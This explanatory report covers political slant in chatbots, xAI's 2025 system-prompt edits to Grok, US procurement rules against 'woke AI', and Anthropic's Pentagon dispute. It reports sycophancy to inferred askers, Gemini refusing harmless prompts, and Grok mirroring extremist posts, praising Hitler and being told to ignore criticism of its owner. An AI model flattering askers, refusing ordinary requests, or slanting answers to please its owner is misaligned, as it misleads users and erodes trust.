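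A single sentence about the person asking can reverse a model's apparent politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models two political quizzes and a large set of questions from American opinion polls. They compared the models' poll answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan poll questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time.

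The researchers then added an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and the share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to between 85% and 93%, a much smaller change.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already assuming a left-leaning asker. When asked to describe the person behind the plain questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the measured slant is a kind of sycophancy. But some of the asymmetry arises simply because a model that starts at 75% has more room to fall than to rise. Models' reports about their own assumptions are also weak evidence of what drives their answers.

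The result means that a conservative who mentions their politics may get conservative answers from a chatbot that tests as liberal. The left-leaning default matters most for people who say nothing about themselves, such as a student looking up the death penalty for an essay.

A chatbot's score also depends on how the test is given. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, to eight smaller models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages and 300 variations of wording and format. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format had a large influence on the result. A single score from this quiz is therefore weak evidence of a model's politics unless the tester has tried several versions.

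### Where does the slant come from?

The text that models learn from is an obvious possible cause of their political lean. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk and others accuse of leaning left. The best evidence for a shared source is that models from rival companies, in two countries and under owners with opposite politics, nearly all lean the same way. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other models, or even from their output. But this evidence is circumstantial, since the companies also use similar post-training methods, which could produce the same lean.

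The evidence on post-training is mixed. One comparison of models before and after post-training found that it generally increased their liberal lean, but in *PoliticsBench*, Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 before and 26.1 after, which is no real difference. In a 2024 experiment, Fulay and colleagues trained models to reward only truthfulness, and these models still came to favour left-leaning statements slightly. This may be because the left is more often right, or because the collections of "true" statements that researchers use come from institutions that lean left, and the result alone doesn't show which.

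The critic who repeated the Post's test adds a commercial explanation. Google got awkward headlines in 2024 when Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, but a company whose chatbot praises Hitler can lose customers for good. Companies therefore train hardest against racist abuse. Such abuse often appears next to ordinary conservative opinions online, so a model that learns to avoid the abuse may tend to avoid those opinions too. Nobody has tested this directly. If this explanation is right, companies gave their products a political slant by accident while trying only to protect their reputations.

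Part of the measured slant may also come from using an American scale. The Post counted support for a single-payer health system as left-leaning, but many British conservatives support public health care, and the same model has to serve both countries. American parties also change their positions over time, and a model that defends free trade would have sounded Republican in 2005.

Many conservatives blame the companies' staff, who are mostly more liberal than the country. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan says more generally that a company's decisions while building a chatbot can embed values in it. Staff politics probably have some influence on those decisions. But if they were the main cause, Musk's company should have produced a clearly different chatbot, and on most of these tests it didn't.

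### Three edits to Grok

Musk promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to "woke" chatbots, and in 2025 people at xAI tried several times to change its political answers by editing its system prompt.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The edit failed as soon as people could read it, because xAI had marketed Grok as truth-seeking and the instruction made it disregard criticism of its owner and the president. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without approval. xAI removed the instruction.

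On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. There is no good evidence that white South Africans are victims of a genocide, but Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often complained about the treatment of white farmers. xAI said that early that morning someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic, in breach of company rules. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

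The worst failure came after 6 July, when xAI instructed Grok, in a new line of its published prompt, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. Two days later Grok praised Hitler on X, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

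In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, rather than the line it had removed. xAI said the update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok's replies to extremist posts could therefore be extremist too. xAI deleted the old code and reorganised the system to prevent a repeat.

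The review xAI promised in May evidently didn't prevent the July failure. Publishing the prompt helped outsiders spot the new line, but if xAI's explanation is right, the instructions that caused the failure were somewhere else.

It is harder to say who wanted these changes. The February and May edits both suited Musk's views, and xAI blamed employees for both. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered either edit. He may have known nothing about them, and an employee might have tried to please him without being told to. Musk is more closely linked to the July changes, because he had complained publicly about Grok's answers and announced that xAI was improving it.

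### Did Grok's politics change?

Two comparisons found that Grok's politics did shift, at least for a time. The New York Times put the same political questions to the May and July 2025 versions of Grok. Brookings recounts that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. Asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok had named misinformation and disinformation, an answer Musk promised to fix by morning. The new version named low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

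Brookings compared chatbots' answers with earlier results from the researcher David Rozado and found that, among mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved. The Brookings team used Rozado's exact wording, asked every question three times in new chats and took the most common answer. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass, but a Pew Research Center quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

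Brookings thinks fine-tuning, a form of post-training, most likely explains the shift. That may be true of the general change between versions, but an overnight change to one answer looks more like an edit to the chatbot's instructions, because post-training usually takes days or weeks.

Later results suggest that xAI changed Grok's answers on particular subjects and left much of the rest alone. In the Post's 2026 test, Grok gave only the right's arguments on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public position, while many of its other answers leaned left. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that subject. In *PoliticsBench*, Grok's scores varied more from scenario to scenario than those of any other model. That would fit a chatbot that is strongly conservative on a few subjects, but twenty scenarios are too few to prove it.

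Training can change a model more thoroughly. Rozado showed that he could move a model to a chosen political position with modest computing power and little training data (Mind Matters, 2024). Gab seems to have done this with Arya, which took the most right-wing position available on the Pew quiz in the Brookings test. But Arya changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and wrote "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree". Heavy-handed training may have damaged its other abilities. When the Post later asked for short arguments instead of quiz answers, Arya gave a left-leaning one twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

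Truth Social, Trump's social network, took an easier approach with its chatbot, which runs on technology from the search company Perplexity and cites a handful of mostly conservative outlets. Brookings still found that its answers leaned left, so the choice of sources changed the chatbot's appearance more than its conclusions.

### Why can one sentence change so much?

A system prompt precedes every conversation, so the model takes it into account whatever the user asks. This is why, in May, an instruction about South Africa affected the answer to a question about baseball. A developer who wants an instruction to apply to only one subject has to say so, and the model has to judge correctly when that subject has come up.

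An instruction can also affect opinions it doesn't mention, because the model has learned from its training text which words, opinions and tones tend to go together. Writers who boast that they aren't afraid to offend the politically correct include comedians and ordinary conservatives, but also people who post racist abuse. An instruction to sound like such a writer makes all of their typical opinions more likely, including ones the developer did not intend. This is an interpretation of what happened in July, but the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel supports it, since the words "conservative Republican" changed a model's answers to hundreds of questions that the sentence containing them did not mention.

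An instruction with no political content can have a political effect. In the replication of the Post's test, the rules about length and style alone raised GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from 34% to about 80%. One of them, "Do not give the essay a title", seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The critic suspects that the word "essay" led the model to argue for one side.

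Rare failures become visible when a chatbot is widely used. If it writes a million public replies a day and a new instruction makes one in a thousand of them offensive, it will post 1,000 offensive replies a day. A developer who tests the instruction on 100 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Users who notice the new behaviour will also try to provoke it, as they did with Grok.

A company can use the same sensitivity to reduce slant, as the survey's neutrality instruction did. Anthropic puts similar language in Claude's system prompt and says it makes a substantial difference. xAI later told Grok that it could ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on subjective political questions, according to Khetan and Khetan. Grok can then explain both sides of the death penalty to someone who demands a yes or no, but it can also refuse to give a one-sided answer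 to someone with a good reason to want one, such as a student preparing for a debate.

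## How does the US government press for politically neutral chatbots?

In July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to stop buying "woke" AI. It cited a February 2024 incident in which Google introduced a new bias into its Gemini chatbot while trying to correct another.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had let Gemini users generate pictures of people since the start of that month. Image generators reproduce patterns in the pictures they are trained on, so a request for a doctor may nearly always produce a white man. Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. But NBC Los Angeles reported that when a user asked for a German soldier in 1943, Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers in German uniforms, and that its medieval British kings included a woman.

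Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* for pictures that were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports his explanation that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had separately become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Gemini treated a request for a medieval British king, which largely settles the king's race, the same way as a request for a doctor, which leaves race open.

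The affair became the standard example of left-wing bias in AI partly because the pictures were easy to share. A single picture of an Asian woman in a Wehrmacht uniform is obviously absurd, while a bias towards drawing doctors as white men appears only when somebody counts hundreds of pictures. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described a tool that often downplayed or ignored white people.

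Critics were right that Google made a value judgement when it decided how often Gemini should show people of different races. But Google said it had made a reasonable adjustment and left out the necessary exceptions. That explains the images of minorities as Nazi soldiers better than a wish to favour minorities does, because portraying people as Nazis doesn't favour them.

In late August 2024 Google announced that it would again let users generate pictures of people within days, starting with paying users who wrote in English, according to Quartz. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. Public ridicule had led Google to withdraw the feature for six months without an order from any agency.

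### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also says "another AI model" refused to celebrate white people's achievements. But Fox Business reported such refusals by Gemini, which had also produced images like those in the first example, so both examples may come from one company's mistake.

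Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

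That last exception apparently lets a company keep a political judgement in its model if it discloses the judgement, for instance by publishing the system prompt. The order directs the White House budget office to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle this way and, where practicable, to avoid requiring them to hand over the model itself.

The order binds federal agencies, including the military departments, and applies to companies only through their federal contracts. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays for the system's removal. The order also provides for exceptions for national security systems and allowances for technical limits.

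Supporters reasonably argue that an agency shouldn't spend public money on a chatbot that gives staff or citizens one party's opinions, and tests from that year found that most chatbots leaned left. But the order's two principles can conflict. Suppose an economist at the Labor Department asks why Black Americans earn less on average than white Americans. A truthful answer has to cover the research on discrimination, yet the order lists "systemic racism" among the concepts that belong to DEI, so the vendor can't be sure which answer would satisfy the agency. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* raises a similar question about what freedom from dogmas such as DEI means in practice.

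When Trump signed the order, he went further than its text and encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The appeal had no legal force, but Trump also decides how the government treats those companies.

### The budget office's version

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its guidance in December 2025, about three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

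Most of the guidance is about paperwork. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, what kinds of output the filters block, and the results of bias tests such as "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Anthropic had published a test of that kind a month earlier, so AI companies may have influenced what the government accepts as evidence of neutrality.

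Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance as too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts. But the guidance could still cost a careless vendor a lot of money, because OMB told agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a materially false claim for payment. A vendor that promised neutrality while knowing its model was slanted could therefore be accused of fraud.

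Individual agencies then had to put the principles into their own contracts. In May, for example, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) told contracting officers to include the principles when planning purchases and inviting offers.

### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many other agencies buy, so its standard wording applies widely. The GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October.

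| Text | Names DEI? | What the vendor must do | Who tests for slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Comply with both principles | Not specified, but vendors may disclose their own tests |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | No | Comply, and supply documents | The vendor, if the agency asks |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | The government, with undisclosed tests |
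| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | "Ensure" compliance | The government, which must reveal a test only if it penalises the vendor for bias |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | No | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | The government |

Unlike the order, GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited intentional ideological judgements even when a user requested or could see them, so disclosure would no longer have protected a vendor. The draft also barred models from refusing government requests because of a company's discretionary policies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over a similar issue.

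Some critics of the March draft shared the administration's aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that it would undermine Trump's own AI policy by favouring companies for "political compliance rather than technical excellence". It also warned that later administrations of any party would exploit the precedent. The law firm Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* pointed out that the draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a safety measure. The federal government might treat a company's tests for racial bias, which some state laws increasingly require, as ideological.

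In June GSA removed the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA made the neutrality duty stricter by deleting the words "commercial efforts". The new draft also listed ways a slant might enter a model, such as through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

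No vendor can ensure that a chatbot never gives a politically biased answer. OpenAI estimates that at most 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers are biased. At that rate, an agency whose staff asked 500,000 questions a day would get 50 biased answers. Each one could breach a duty to ensure compliance, whereas a duty to make an effort to comply allows for occasional failures.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected on similar grounds. It said that words such as "neutral" were too unclear to turn into technical measures, and that the draft contradicted itself by telling vendors to reduce bias while apparently discouraging the filters they would use to do so. Palantir, which resells other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to Will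 (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

Civil-liberties groups worried more about who would judge the answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups asked GSA to remove the principles altogether (EPIC, 2026). They argued that undefined standards and government-run tests would let an administration press developers to adjust their models to its political aims, but they welcomed the draft's protections for privacy and government data.

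### What the final clause kept

GSA's final clause no longer requires neutrality or forbids building in "partisan or ideological judgments". It asks vendors to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to have the model acknowledge uncertainty, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This roughly keeps the executive order's truth-seeking principle and drops its neutrality principle. A vendor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value.

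But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must still supply documents about the unbiased AI principles on request. The final clause is tougher than the June draft in one respect, because it lets an agency suspend a model "at any time", whereas the draft allowed suspension until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards.

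Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when most references to the principles disappeared (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though with less opportunity than before. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still feared that some terms would keep companies out of the market.

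GSA said it had taken such comments into account, and the changes closely match the objections. This is good evidence that pressure from vendors and campaigners altered the government's demands. It is harder to establish whether those demands affected the vendors' chatbots.

The Pentagon still uses the wording that GSA removed. On 20 October, the day after the clause took effect, it sent its buyers templates for documenting and enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles". Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory under the memo, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk. According to LexBlog, the Pentagon had already said in January that it wanted AI free from "ideological 'tuning'". A company could therefore have to meet neutrality requirements when it sells a model to the Pentagon,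 even if its GSA contract for the same model barely mentions neutrality.

### Letters from Congress and Missouri

Officials can also press companies without buying anything. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pushed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. He did not write to Musk's xAI.

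Congress has a legitimate interest in whether a previous administration pressured companies, and Jordan didn't tell them in his letter to change any answers. But the letter came from a committee that can issue subpoenas, and it showed companies that safeguards against bias or misinformation might bring them before Congress. An inquiry into jawboning, or informal official pressure, can therefore put the same kind of pressure on companies.

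In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to object that chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to order the five most recent presidents by their record on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how they shaped such answers. According to press reports, Microsoft's Copilot had declined to give a ranking.

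A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and consumer protection law mostly covers false or misleading claims about what a business sells. Bailey would have had a better case if a company had advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to attack Trump. He had not sued over the ranking by the time he left office that September.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment lets officials criticise a company and try to persuade it, but not threaten it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the titles. The commission had no power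 to ban a book, but the Court held that its notices were unconstitutional censorship.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. She had allegedly told one insurer that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would be coercion. To decide whether an official's message is coercive, courts consider its tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages, so a plaintiff who wins on the legal principle may still get no remedy.

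*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for anyone other than the pressured company to sue. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pushing platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court dismissed their request for an order against the officials because the plaintiffs couldn't link particular officials' pressure to the removal of particular posts or show that such removals were likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before the officials pressed them. The Court didn't decide whether the pressure violated the First Amendment.

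Buying is different again, because a government has to choose between products and may decide what its own services tell people. But it can't use a contract or grant to control what the other party says elsewhere. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that required private groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money to fight AIDS, because the rule also governed what they said outside the funded work. In an earlier case, it held that officials generally may not end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on public issues.

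### A letter and a clause

A state attorney general might write to a chatbot company, "Your product insults the president. My office enforces the consumer protection law, and I would see less need for an investigation if you corrected this by Friday." This letter has nearly everything that mattered in *Vullo*. The writer has power over the company, mentions a penalty and offers to withhold it in exchange for different speech. The company would have a strong case if the court treated a chatbot's answers as speech, a question the judge in the Garcia case was not prepared to decide. If a city council member with no such power only called the answer unfair and asked the company to reconsider, that would be persuasion.

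Bailey's real letters fall between these examples, though closer to the threat. He had the power to sue and cited a law, but he asked for records and did not set a deadline for a more favorable ranking.

The company is best placed to challenge the threat, but it may prefer to edit the system prompt and avoid a fight with its regulator. A user who then gets a blander answer would face the problem from *Murthy*. She would have to show that the letter caused the change, even though she can't see the prompt and the company might have changed it for commercial reasons.

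A contract clause might say, "The chatbot supplied to this agency must answer factual questions accurately, and the agency may stop using it if tests find unsolicited ideological content." This is probably lawful, because it describes a product that the agency will use and leaves the company free to sell a different one to everybody else. GSA's final clause resembles it. A clause that also covered the company's public chatbot would look much more like the AIDS rule. The order's wording creates some risk here because it refers to how a model was "developed", and a company usually builds its public and government products on the same model.

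An agency could use even a lawful clause to punish a company. If the agency ran its tests only after the company's chief executive had criticised the president, and then suspended the chatbot over a handful of answers, the company could argue that the tests were a pretext for retaliation. A vague term such as "ideological content" would make the pretext harder to prove, because almost any chatbot will produce some.

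### Have companies changed their products?

AI companies have announced many changes related to political bias. In April 2025 Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that its new Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7%. That August it made the conservative activist Robby Starbuck an adviser on political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests in the autumn. Both had offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, so they evidently wanted the government as a customer.

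It is unclear how much the order influenced these announcements. Starbuck's role was part of a settlement after he sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, so the lawsuit explains it better than the order does. Llama 4 came out three months before the order, though after Trump had returned to office. GPT-5, which showed less bias than its predecessors on OpenAI's test, came out about two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have affected much of its training. Companies may have been anticipating what the government wanted, but users were also complaining about slanted or evasive answers.

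In tests, chatbots' behaviour changed less than the announcements suggest. In the Brookings comparison, only Grok had clearly moved to the right, which its owner had wanted regardless of government pressure. Eleven months after the order, GPT-5.5 still leaned left in The Washington Post's test and, more mildly, in the critic's replication. Llama 4 refused less often but was not even-handed, coming last on Anthropic's test of equal help.

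These tests can't rule out a later or narrower effect. OMB's guidance began applying to new contracts in December 2025, and GSA's clause has been in force for less than two months. A vendor could also satisfy an agency by adding instructions to the government's version without changing the public chatbot. Outsiders normally can't test that version, and no agency appears to have published results from its own tests. If an agency put the same paired questions to both versions and released the answers, people could judge whether federal employees were getting a more accurate chatbot or just one that suited the administration better.

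## Can a government customer make a company drop its limits on use?

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must let the military use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. By early March 2026 the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and labelled the company a security risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the contract terms, emails and official posts. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agree on most of the events she describes.

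### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was already looser than the public one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", which here means the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

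No technical safeguard enforced these two rules. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The dispute was therefore about a promise, and only the Pentagon could know whether it was keeping it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to run them and that a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can often buy Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn that data into a record of where millions of people go.

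### The deadline and the ban

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered his department to include the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the phrase. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

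Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then applied the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with one Pentagon contract from using Claude to plan deliveries to airlines.

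Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon made its designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
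|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: request to suspend it refused |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin's August judgment also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but government lawyers later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin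 noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and doesn't cover a supplier that argues openly about contract terms.

The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, MeriTalk reported. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation in September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the statute or the Constitution, and Judge Karen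 LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk.

The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement, because a domestic company with no hostile government behind it fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". The appeals court was also reviewing a single designation, without the boycott of contractors that Lin had found excessive. But the judges also plainly disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's account. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat.

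Officials have contradicted one another about Anthropic's standing with the government. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, said that the company and the government were "in tune together". A day later Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). "It seems contradictory because it is," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist. She pointed out that the Pentagon was already calling Anthropic a risk in the spring, while the Pentagon's National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model.

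Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, although Lin has ruled that the wider ban was illegal.

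### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Soldiers also need to know in advance what they will be able to use their equipment for. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the offer was unworkable, because an officer facing incoming drones can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Eastman (2026) defends the September ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

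The best reply is that the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Lin accepted that it was free to leave. Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weaker check than it sounds when the customer helps define what is lawful. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons.

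Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell a use it considers unsafe, and that the government may not punish it for refusing and explaining why. The first part is strongest for weapons, because the developer knows better than most customers where its model fails. It is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objected mainly that the law gives Americans too little protection, rather than that Claude would do the job badly. That is a political judgement, and a critic can fairly answer that Congress should make it. If every supplier of an important technology set its own conditions, company policy would start to replace legislation.

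The government also responded to the claim of retaliation, saying that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. Two of the appeals judges suggested at the May hearing that unpredictable technology and lost trust were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lost trust is a good reason to end a contract, but it does little to justify forbidding contractors to trade with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order such a ban. Writing in the legal publication Lawfare, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) likewise granted that the Pentagon had real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor but thought the designation went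 beyond the law.

### What did OpenAI, Google and xAI accept?

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and he did. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. It later published some of the agreement's wording, which it tightened in early March after criticism. Google's and xAI's terms are known mainly from press reports.

| Company | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
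|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its offer) | Most military uses | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for such weapons without appropriate human oversight |
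| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit made public | No separate limit made public |

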